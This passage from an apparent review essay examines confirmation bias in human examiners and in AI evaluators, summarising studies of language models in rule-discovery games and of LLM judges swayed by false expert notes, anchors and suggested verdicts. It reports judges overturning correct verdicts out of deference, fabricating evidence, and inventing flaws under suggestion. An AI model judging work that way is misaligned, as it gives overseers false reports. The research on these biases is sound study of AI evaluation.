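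The procedure addresses a real weakness in how examiners mark fingerprints. In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison* (2015), Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues had 170 examiners mark the features of a print before and after seeing a second print to compare it with. In 90% of declared matches, the examiner had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been sound corrections, since a clear print can help an examiner make sense of a blurred one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print.

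The evidence that context biases examiners is much stronger than the evidence that unmasking reduces their errors, because few trials have compared error rates with and without it. Unmasking also addresses suspicions that come from outside the material being judged. A hypothesis-first evaluator forms its suspicion from the answer it has to grade, so a developer can't hide the source. The developer could instead ask a second evaluator to work out the ticket sum without telling it that anyone doubts the line.

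A related method is to have people decide before they see an adviser's opinion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including asking for their own decision first. As a group, these methods reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

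Deciding first therefore protects people from someone else's suspicion by making them more attached to their own. O'Brien's police file studies show the drawback, since naming a suspect early biased how people read the rest of the file. The method suits an evaluator that is about to receive an expert's note, but it is little help to one that is biased by its own first guess.

### Training people to recognize the bias

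Training might change how people approach any problem, so that they don't have to apply a procedure every time. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a detective game in which players search for a missing neighbor and make decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias. After each level, the game explains the bias, tells players how much they showed it, and gives them practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned people to play the game or watch a 30-minute video on the same biases. Confirmation bias fell by 1.09 standard deviations immediately after the game and was still down by 0.58 two months later. The video reduced it by 0.38 and 0.26 at the same points.

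There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests several times. That can't explain why the game reduced bias more than the video, since both groups took the same tests. People could also tell from the tests that someone was checking for bias.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that clue. They gave 290 business students an apparently unrelated case in one of their courses. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case made racing look attractive, but anyone who compared two graphs carefully could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the students who had already played the game, 59% chose to race, compared with 72% of those who had not played it yet. That is a relative reduction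 of 19%. (The original article gives 29%, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%.)

Students chose their own sessions, so the researchers did not randomly assign who trained first. The result held when the researchers compared only students who had played within a few days of the case, before or after, which makes it less likely that better decision makers had signed up earlier. But the cautious choice was the right answer in this case, so training that made people warier of any option that looked attractive would have produced the same result. The researchers adjusted for how confident students felt, which only partly rules out this explanation.

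In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the crucial fact. The training seems to have weakened support for the favored idea without leading students to more of the evidence against it, a pattern more likely to reduce false alarms than missed flaws. However, the students may have written their reasons after deciding, so the justifications are an imperfect record of their thinking.

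### Ranking the methods

The ranking below favors methods supported by randomized trials that different researchers have repeated over methods that only seem likely to work. The last two columns apply the results to flaw-finding by analogy, because none of these trials asked people to find flaws in an answer and counted both kinds of error.

| Method, strongest evidence first | Evidence in people | False alarms | Missed flaws |
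|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Several randomized trials, one with experts | Should fall | Could rise if the suspicion is right |
| Looking for two rules | Large, repeated effect, but in one kind of puzzle | Largely untested | Could fall |
| Explaining a plausible alternative | Three experiments by one team | Should fall | Could fall if it prompts further ideas |
| Training | Large effects on tests, one field study without random assignment | Should fall | No sign of a fall |
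| Deciding before seeing advice | A few trials | Should fall if the advice is wrong | Could rise if the advice is right |
| Sequential unmasking | Strong evidence of the problem, little on the remedy | Should fall if the suspicion comes from outside | Largely untested |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | Several trials, mostly without benefit | Little or no effect | Depends on which hypotheses are listed |

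Considering the opposite ranks above the two-rule task because it has worked on trivia questions, political evidence and car prices. The two-rule task has a larger effect, but in a narrower setting. For finding missed flaws, the order would be reversed, because arguing against a suspicion about the ticket sum gives the evaluator no reason to check the coach fare.

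## Rule-discovery experiments on language models

Researchers have tried two remedies for human confirmation bias on language models. One is the two-rule method, which helps people notice what their first idea leaves out. The researchers used games based on Wason's number task, in which the model forms its own guess about a hidden rule, chooses a test and learns the result.

### Wason's task over 45 rounds

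Jhaveri and colleagues gave a model three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and had it alternate between guessing the rule and proposing three new numbers. The model learned whether each new set fitted the rule, but got no feedback on its guesses. Each episode ran for 45 rounds and counted as a success if the model stated the right rule at any point.

The 80 test episodes used 16 rules in groups of four, and each episode's starting numbers fitted all four rules in one group. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. Any of these could be the hidden rule, so a model that settled on the first pattern it found would usually be wrong.

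To measure confirmation bias, the researchers classified each test as compatible if its numbers fit the tested model's latest guess and incompatible otherwise. If the guess is "all odd", then 3, 7, 5 is compatible and 3, 7, 4 is incompatible. The researchers had another language model turn each guess into a short program, which they ran on the next test. One researcher checked 200 classifications and agreed with 197. The measure is the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, so a ratio of 0.25 means one test in five went against the guess.

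The paper's total of eleven models includes three of its eight models twice, once with extended reasoning (writing out long working before answering) and once without. All eleven favored compatible tests. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a ratio of 0.66. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of episodes, always with its first guess, so its tests did not raise its success rate.

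The three models that played both ways give the cleanest comparison:

| Model | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Extended reasoning raised success even though the models ran a smaller share of disconfirming tests. It seems to have helped them learn more from the results. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B got fewer episodes right on its first guess (12, down from 18) but got 21 more right after testing, up from 8.

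Across models and prompts, higher ratios were associated with higher success. The pattern was less regular within a single model. With extended reasoning and no remedy, four of the six models had a higher ratio in the episodes they solved than in those they didn't, while the other two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had a lower one.

### Two human remedies as prompts

One remedy, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a feature of the example, think of numbers with the opposite feature, and test them. If the new numbers still fit the rule, the original feature probably doesn't matter. The other remedy, Dual-Goal, is the two-rule method with the same DAX and MED labels.

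The average success rates were:

| | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues' main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is an average across the two remedies and covers only the top row. Without extended reasoning, Dual-Goal cut the success rate from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for Qwen3-14B, and slightly lowered it for Llama 3.3 70B. All eight of Qwen3-32B's successes under Dual-Goal came on the first guess. These models wrote only a line or two per turn, which may have left them too little space to keep track of two rules.

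The remedies usually raised the ratio too, but they may also have helped in other ways. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59%, while its ratio stayed almost the same (0.36 and 0.37). The remedies' effect also depended on the type of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 6 to 14 successes out of 15 on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 13 to 8 on rules about odd and even numbers.

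In a further experiment, the researchers gave the three Qwen models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. With only four tests per episode, the models found the rule 69% to 79% of the time without any remedy. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger models but raised their success by at most two points. Picking a rule from a list is easier than inventing one, so this result doesn't show that disconfirming tests are useless. It suggests that part of the difficulty in the main experiment was thinking of the right rule. An evaluator has the same problem when its guesses leave out the real flaw.

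### Training the habit into a model

A developer might prefer a model that tests its guesses well without a special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues collected the test turns that models produced under Think-in-Opposites, then trained models to produce the same turns when given only the ordinary prompt. They used 72,000 turns from 1,600 episodes whose rules differed from those in the final test.

Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% when trained on its own turns. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% when trained on its own turns, just short of statistical significance, and to 59% when trained on Qwen3-32B's. Much of the gain to 59% came from the stronger teacher, because training on Qwen3-32B's ordinary turns, written without the remedy, had already raised Qwen3-8B to 44%.

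The researchers then tried the trained models on the Blicket test, a task from developmental psychology in which a machine switches on depending on which objects are placed on it. The player must work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% after training on number rules alone, but the untrained model reached 86% when the prompt told it to think in opposites. Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 32% to 34% after training.

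They also tested self-correction on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. Training raised Qwen3-8B's final score from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on BeyondAIME. Qwen3-32B's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, could be due to chance.

The mathematics result is the closest of these to an evaluator's work, because the model has to find the fault in a written solution. The researchers compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on its own ordinary test turns would have shown whether the gain came from learning to disconfirm or from the extra training. The models also had conclusive evidence that their answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether training makes a model find errors in correct work.

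### Categories instead of numbers

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticized Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess related to the true rule. This relation matters because disconfirming tests are the best choice only when the guess is too narrow. In the paper's game, the hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". On each turn, the player either proposes three more items and states its current guess and reasons, or makes a final guess. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

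GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. GPT-5-Nano won only 12%, even with extended reasoning.

Models that ran more positive tests won less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games and estimated that a typical player would win about 88% of the time if it never ran a positive test and about 10% of the time if it ran only positive tests.

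Difficulty may explain some of the link between positive testing and failure, because a hard game could cause both. A player that can't think of a broader category has little to test outside its guess. Consistent with this, games whose rule was "artifact" had the lowest success and the most positive testing.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then had GPT-5 Mini classify each guess as narrower than the rule, wider, partly overlapping, separate or identical. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns. Partly overlapping guesses were more common in failed games than in successful ones, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat. Some of the stronger models reached the right rule but dropped it, or ran out of turns before making it their final guess.

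Players in failed games also guessed rules based on features of the words, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its failed games. These guesses may be a symptom of being stuck, since failed games last longer and give a player more time to try strange ideas. The museum evaluator's suspicion of the odd-looking ticket sum resembles these guesses.

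In both studies, models that tested examples that didn't fit their guesses found more rules, and most of the rules were ones that such tests help to find. Their results on extended reasoning seem to conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that most reasoning models ran fewer positive tests, which use examples that fit the guess, while Jhaveri and colleagues found that the same model ran more of them with reasoning switched on. The second comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models in the first also differed in size, age and training.

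### Newer models

Most later benchmarks measure whether models find the rule, but not how they test it. In February 2026, Hugging Face published results for a card game called Eleusis, in which GPT-5.2 Pro solved 97% of rounds. Many models were badly overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, it was often right only about 20% of the time. The analysis did not cover whether the models chose cards to confirm their guesses.

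*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) comes closer to measuring how players choose tests. Its players propose arrangements of colored blocks to discover a rule. With GPT-5.6 Terra, three types of agent won 27% to 36% of games, while people won 73% of a smaller set of games. Agents built on vision-language models proposed arrangements that were less informative than random ones. Confirmation bias could cause this, but so could trouble reading the images or working out what an arrangement would reveal.

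Strong models still fail many harder tasks. The best of 18 models in *Witness* (2026) solved 24% of its private hidden-rule puzzles. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents experiment on simulated systems to build scientific models of them, and the best of nine solved 48 of 80 tasks. Agents made errors by accepting revisions to their scientific models because the revisions fitted the existing data better. The researchers concluded that testing a model where it might fail would have caught such errors.

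Two other experiments show that newer models can differ greatly in how they go wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents, sometimes after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches also turned up contrary evidence 41 percentage points less often. GLM-5 lost 21 points of accuracy even though its searches found contrary evidence as often as they did without the suggestion, so it must have left that evidence unopened or failed to act on it. Instructions that made agents open more contrary documents sometimes came with lower accuracy.

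*DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence that weakened a conclusion, so they did not have to search for it. GPT-5 Mini recognized 95% of the time that the evidence weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right final answer only 20% of the time. MITRE's participants made much the same mistake. Extended reasoning reduced the bias here but not in the number game, which suggests that it helps more with weighing evidence than with choosing what to look for.

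### From games to evaluators

A model playing a rule-discovery game resembles a hypothesis-first evaluator because it states its own guess and then decides how to check it. Since the guess is its own, deference to an expert or a user can't explain its preference for tests compatible with that guess. The preference is good evidence that many models test their guesses this way without outside influence, which would likely lead an evaluator to miss flaws.

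The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to evaluators. The researchers picked rules for which a narrow first guess was likely and positive tests often couldn't correct it. In Jhaveri and colleagues' episodes with extended reasoning and no remedy, the first guess was right only 8% to 15% of the time. An evaluator that has read a whole answer may guess right much more often. But the models that succeeded after long reasoning needed about 7 to 12 tests on average. An evaluator with a single second reading has far fewer chances to recover from a bad guess.

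The games reveal much less about false alarms because there is always a rule to find, so no episode corresponds to a sound answer in which every suspicion is wrong. The feedback also comes from outside the player. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' game, a separate copy of the same model judged the tests. It made some mistakes, but they had little effect on who won. That copy didn't see the player's guess, so there is no particular reason to expect its mistakes to favor the guess, as there is with an evaluator that judges its own suspicion.

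An evaluator that can run code or look things up is closer to the player in these games. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, tested a similar arrangement on agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps. Before making a change, the agent lists specific ways in which the change could be wrong, then looks up data to test each one. It goes ahead unless the data confirm a suspicion. The researchers varied whether the agent looked for reasons the change was wrong or for conditions that would make it right, and whether it wrote these down before checking. Success rates were:

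| | Written down first | Formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for what could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Looking for what must be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Writing down suspicions first worked best of the four methods, which is encouraging for hypothesis-first evaluators that can consult real data. However, the agent was checking its own next step, and the success rate doesn't separate false alarms from missed flaws. The step that ended each task gives a partial indication. The agent rejected that step in 21% of failed tasks and 3% of successful ones, which suggests that it raised few false alarms but missed many flaws.

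## Experiments that hand an AI judge a suspicion

Players in the rule-discovery games form their own guesses. In other experiments, researchers gave a judge a suspicion and compared its verdicts on the same work with and without it. They found that false suspicions often change verdicts, but their results conflict on whether it is easier to push judges towards condemning good work or approving bad work.

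### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues had four agentic judges grade AI agents' attempts at tasks from five datasets, which covered web research, file organization, databases, terminal work, and software repairs. Automatic checks had already determined whether each attempt succeeded. Each judge first graded every attempt three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the attempt three more times with a note, presented as a domain expert's, that contradicted the majority verdict.

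| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if only false notes appear | Accuracy if every verdict gets a contrary note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 51% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 55% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 67% | 75% |

Software repairs make up about half of these verdicts. If each dataset counts equally, the figure for Opus 4.7 is 40%, the highest of the four. Results varied widely between datasets. Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on databases, while Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 10 of 393 on software repairs. Sonnet 4.6 had also produced those repairs, so a bias toward its own work may explain the low number.

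Some of this deference could be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right three times out of four (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75), so the judge should defer unless it has strong evidence. These notes were right only when the judge was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, but the judges had no way to know that.

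That defense fails when the evidence is conclusive. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, checked several, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then failed the work because the expert had failed it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of that 11% may be due to chance, since a judge's verdicts can vary between runs.

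### Asserting a flaw or asking for a check

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked it to mark the kinds each attempt contained. The note named every kind on the list. Of the errors Sonnet left unmarked without a note, the table shows how many it marked after reading one.

| Feature varied | Version of the note | Additional errors marked |
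|---|---|---|
| Form | Asserts that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Unnamed source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another AI judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

There was no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the additional marks may have been right. Even so, the difference between asserting and asking supports the conjecture that an evaluator is less likely to raise a false alarm when it writes "check the ticket sum" than when it writes "the ticket sum is wrong". Asking still carries a risk, because it made Sonnet mark more than a fifth of the remaining errors.

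The note's position also mattered. Sonnet marked 77% of the remaining errors when the strongest note was in the judge's instructions, but 43% when the note was a single message at the end of the agent's record.

### Overruling its own findings

Notes spoiled verdicts in three ways. The most common in the two Claude judges was over-trust, Brown and colleagues' term for reaching the right conclusion and then reversing it. It accounted for 75% of the spoiled verdicts from Opus and 67% of those from Sonnet. The two open-weight judges more often stopped early or made up evidence.

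Three language models did this sorting, so the researchers had three people independently sort 97 of the cases. By majority, the people classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as stopping early and 9% as fabrication. The models found nearly three times as many fabrications as the people, so the published shares for fabrication are probably too high.

Over-trust covers two different errors. In the database case, the judge openly deferred to the expert. In another case, it treated a minor inaccuracy as a serious error. An agent had to identify five East Asian instruments in a museum, and it called one a huqin where the museum's label was "erhu". With or without the note, the judge learned that an erhu is a type of huqin. Without the note, it treated the name as a minor inaccuracy and passed the work in two of three runs, but with the note it failed the work in all three. An evaluator with its own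 suspicion has no expert to defer to, but it could still treat a harmless oddity as a serious error, as with the unexplained 100 in the ticket sum.

When they took more steps, the Claude judges were more likely to reverse a correct verdict (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open-weight judges were less likely to (−0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B). These correlations are weak, and they don't show that taking more steps causes errors, because the researchers did not assign the number of steps. A judge may keep checking because its findings clash with the note, and a difficult case may both take more steps and be easier to overturn. The pattern does fit the failure types, since the Claude judges had usually found the right answer before they reversed it.

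### Readier to complain, but no better at finding flaws

A suspicion could make a judge better at finding flaws or just more likely to report them. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* with eight language models and 870 pieces of C and C++ code, half of which had a security flaw. They varied what the model read about the code's author, how they described the task, and whether they said an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

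Llama 3.3 caught 41 percentage points more of the flawed code when the earlier verdict was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe", but its false-alarm rate rose by 45 points. Across all the models and all three kinds of context, the false-alarm rate rose about one point for each point the catch rate rose. This looks like a criterion shift. However, only 49% to 55% of the models' reports of a flaw were correct on a set where half the code was flawed, so the models could barely tell flawed code from safe code to begin with. The experiment can't show whether a suspicion would harm discrimination in a judge that was better at telling them apart.

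Not every model followed the suggestion. GPT-5.2's flaw detection rate was 9 points lower after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one. Mistral Small 3 also went against an explicit verdict, but it followed a softer statement that the code had passed or failed its checks.

An AI judge may change to the correct verdict because of a flaw it invented. GPT-5.2 passed nine pieces of flawed code both when it knew nothing about the author and when it read that a junior developer had written them. When it read that a leading security engineer had written them, it reported all nine as vulnerable. All nine changes count as improvements in the verdict score, but GPT-5.2 identified the real flaw in only two pieces, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about the other five.

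A bare number can also change a judge's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 answers of reasonable quality, sometimes showing them a randomly chosen low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 judged messages that people had labeled for compliance. When shown a wrong label for each message, it adopted that label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one.

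### Suspicions about a particular line

The notes in these experiments gave a verdict, a score or a type of error, but no particular place to look. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, supplied claims that a judge could compare with the code. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. A program they had written listed the risky operations in each function and the checks that did or did not protect them. The researchers then altered some of these notes. A false assurance told the judge that a missing check was there, and a false warning told it that an existing check was missing. (They call the second kind a false alarm, but here the tool raises it and not the judge.)

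The comparison is unusually fair because the false and true notes are about the same operations, so the judge looks at the same places in both conditions. The study covers 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four companies. DeepSeek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they were false assurances. False warnings helped it on repaired functions, where it correctly passed 79%, compared with 67% when the notes were true.

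Liu and Gao then fixed their prediction in advance and tested seven new models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, while false warnings moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Four of the seven models missed significantly more flaws after false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. But some judges raised many false alarms whatever they read. Qwen-plus wrongly flagged 69% of repaired functions as vulnerable when given true notes and 61% when given false warnings.

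The models' written answers suggest that this happens because a judge has a reason to search for something it is told is missing, but not for something it is told is present. DeepSeek-chat disputed a false warning in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to check every claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could have caught most of the false assurances but usually didn't look.

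In the same separate check, DeepSeek-chat also rejected 45% of the true warnings. Its rejection of false warnings may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to reject warnings, which could lead it to drop a correct suspicion.

These results suggest that a specific false suspicion is less dangerous than a vague one for an evaluator that guesses the flaw first. If it suspects that 18 × 100 ÷ 4 does not equal 450, it can do the calculation and drop the suspicion. The greater danger may be missing an error in the coach fare, if the evaluator has already assumed that line is correct.

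A small pilot by Liu and Gao found a related problem with checklists. DeepSeek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes, and in 11 with notes. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it passed more functions once it had dealt with every item. It seems to have taken a finished list as a sign that nothing else was wrong. The sample is too small to be sure. Even if the checklist had made five correct pairs wrong and corrected none, the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.06).

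### Easier to condemn or easier to approve?

Brown and colleagues found that notes falsely claiming failure usually persuaded the judges more than notes falsely claiming success, the opposite of what Liu and Gao's results would suggest. The table shows how many correct verdicts each kind of note overturned across the four judges.

| Dataset | Successful work, note of failure | Failed work, note of success |
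|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File organization | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

The two studies' results may differ because Brown and colleagues used bare verdicts, while Liu and Gao used checkable claims. Brown and colleagues' note of failure referred to "some" unmet requirements without naming any. To disprove it, a judge has to confirm that every requirement was met, and a long task usually has something debatable in it. The note of success covered all the requirements, so a single unmet one disproves it. In Liu and Gao's experiment, a judge can disprove a warning by finding the supposedly missing check, but disproving an assurance can mean establishing that no such check exists. If this explanation is right, judges in both studies resisted the claim that was easier to disprove.

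Liu and Gao's separate check offers some support for this. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, DeepSeek-chat rejected every false claim about 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the flawed ones. The difference in difficulty was modest, though, because many false assurances cited a line that plainly contained no check.

Other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. Shahriar and colleagues used bare verdicts on code from the same collection as Liu and Gao, so "vulnerable" should have moved their models more than "safe" did. For five models that followed the earlier verdict, an explicit "safe" lowered the catch rate by about 11 percentage points, and an explicit "vulnerable" raised it by 8. With softer wording, "safe" lowered it by 4 points and "vulnerable" raised it by 8. Which verdict had the larger effect therefore depended on the phrasing, even when the note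 contained nothing to check.

Brown and colleagues' software repairs are another exception, because there the same bare notes had more effect when they favored approval. The researchers suggest that it is hard to persuade a judge to fail a repair when the record shows tests succeeding, and that the judges may have seen this well-known benchmark in training. A judge's starting point also matters, since a judge that already condemns nearly everything has little room to condemn more. None of these experiments gave the same judges both bare and checkable notes about the same work, so they can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the material.

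### Warnings, evidence and separate checks

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. A flip is harmful when the note changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and helpful when it changes a wrong verdict to a correct one. The starting rate for harmful flips differs from Sonnet's 11% in the earlier table, so the rates below are best compared with one another.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
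|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to review failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

At these rates, the warning improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the notes that contradict the judge are correct. Above that, it blocks more corrections than errors. Not every correction reflects better judgment, since only about a third of the helpful flips across the four judges came from a useful new check, such as finding an archived copy of a web page that the judge couldn't open. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an unexpected kind.

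Other evidence on warnings is mixed. In the compliance test, Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier labels, which cut its adoption of wrong labels from 10% to 4%. A similar warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Asking it to reason through each criterion increased the drop in its score from 0.43 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale.

Liu and Gao tested ways to counter false assurances, mostly on DeepSeek-chat. The figures below show how each one changed the share of flawed functions caught, compared with presenting the same false notes plainly.

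| Remedy | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Original functions | +18 points |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | New functions | +8 points, not significant |
| Reach a verdict before seeing the notes | Development set | +5 points |
| Check claims separately, hide the rejected ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check claims separately, show the rejected ones | Final test | +12 points |
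| The same, with Qwen-plus | Final test | +6 points, not significant |

The rewording did best of four remedies at first, but the researchers had picked it using the same functions on which they measured its gain. For the final test, they fixed the remedy and the hypothesis before testing on new functions, which makes the 12-point gain more trustworthy. Having the judge reach a verdict first, a method that can protect people from wrong advice, did little against false assurances. However, it was the only remedy that made true notes measurably more useful, adding 5 points to accuracy on the development set.

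Separating the check from the verdict is also promising for a hypothesis-first evaluator, since one model call could work out the ticket sum before another decides whether the answer is wrong. But the final test was about false assurances. If the separate check also rejected nearly half of an evaluator's correct suspicions, it could cause missed flaws. DeepSeek-chat did not show this problem, as its accuracy with true notes stayed the same.

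An AI judge can also gather evidence before considering any verdict. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked two small models to look for "code smells", which are signs of poor software design. In one condition, they told the models that the code had passed an analysis tool and instructed them to report no smell. Neither model caught any cases of feature envy, in which a piece of code relies too heavily on another part of the program. When a different prompt made the models list signs of the smell before reaching a verdict, they caught 39% and 59% of the cases.

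Besides changing the order, the remedy described the claim as unverified and dropped the instruction to report no smell. Some of the supposed harm was also beneficial. Qwen2.5-Coder changed 73% of its feature-envy verdicts to "none", but fewer than a quarter of those samples could have had the smell, so most of the changes removed false alarms. With the evidence-first prompt, about two-thirds of its feature-envy reports were still false.

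### When the suspicion is the judge's own

A model may be more attached to its own idea than to someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. Some trials included advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first choice and 33% when the researchers hid it. When it saw its first choice and received no advice, it never changed its answer. This attachment disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model.

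An experiment that supplies the suspicion leaves out an evaluator's attachment to its own guess, so it may underestimate how firmly the evaluator holds that guess. But Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave contradictory advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify, so an outside note that contradicts a judge may have an influence that the judge's own guess lacks. Neither effect carries over directly to evaluation, because the models were choosing a latitude and had no text to reread for evidence.

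A note may influence a judge even if the judge isn't trying to please whoever wrote it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed false claims from sources other than the user. A user's false claim also shifted the models' answers by a similar amount whether the answers would be seen by the user or only by a private grader. If a claim can sway a model simply by being in the text it reads, a judge's own written suspicion might sway it too, but the experiment did not test that.

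Experiments that supply the suspicion also can't measure how often an evaluator guesses correctly or which flaws it fails to suspect. Liu and Gao used each function's repair to decide which operations the relevant notes should cover, so those notes pointed the judge to the right part of the code. An evaluator that forms its own suspicion has to find that part itself.

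## Experiments that change the steps an AI judge follows

Some experiments keep the work being judged the same and change what the judge has to do. The judge may have to explain its verdict, propose a fix, or give its reasons before deciding. In most of these experiments nobody tells the judge what to suspect, so any expectation comes from the judge itself or from the wording of its instructions.

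### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen asked five language models whether short Python programs did what their descriptions required. The models could not run the code. There were over 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

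On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the first prompt and 73.2% under the third. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Under the third, longer prompt, it caught four more buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones.

The table gives the false-alarm rates for all five models on these tasks. The last two columns give discrimination and the criterion for the first and third prompts, calculated with the usual correction for rates near 100%.

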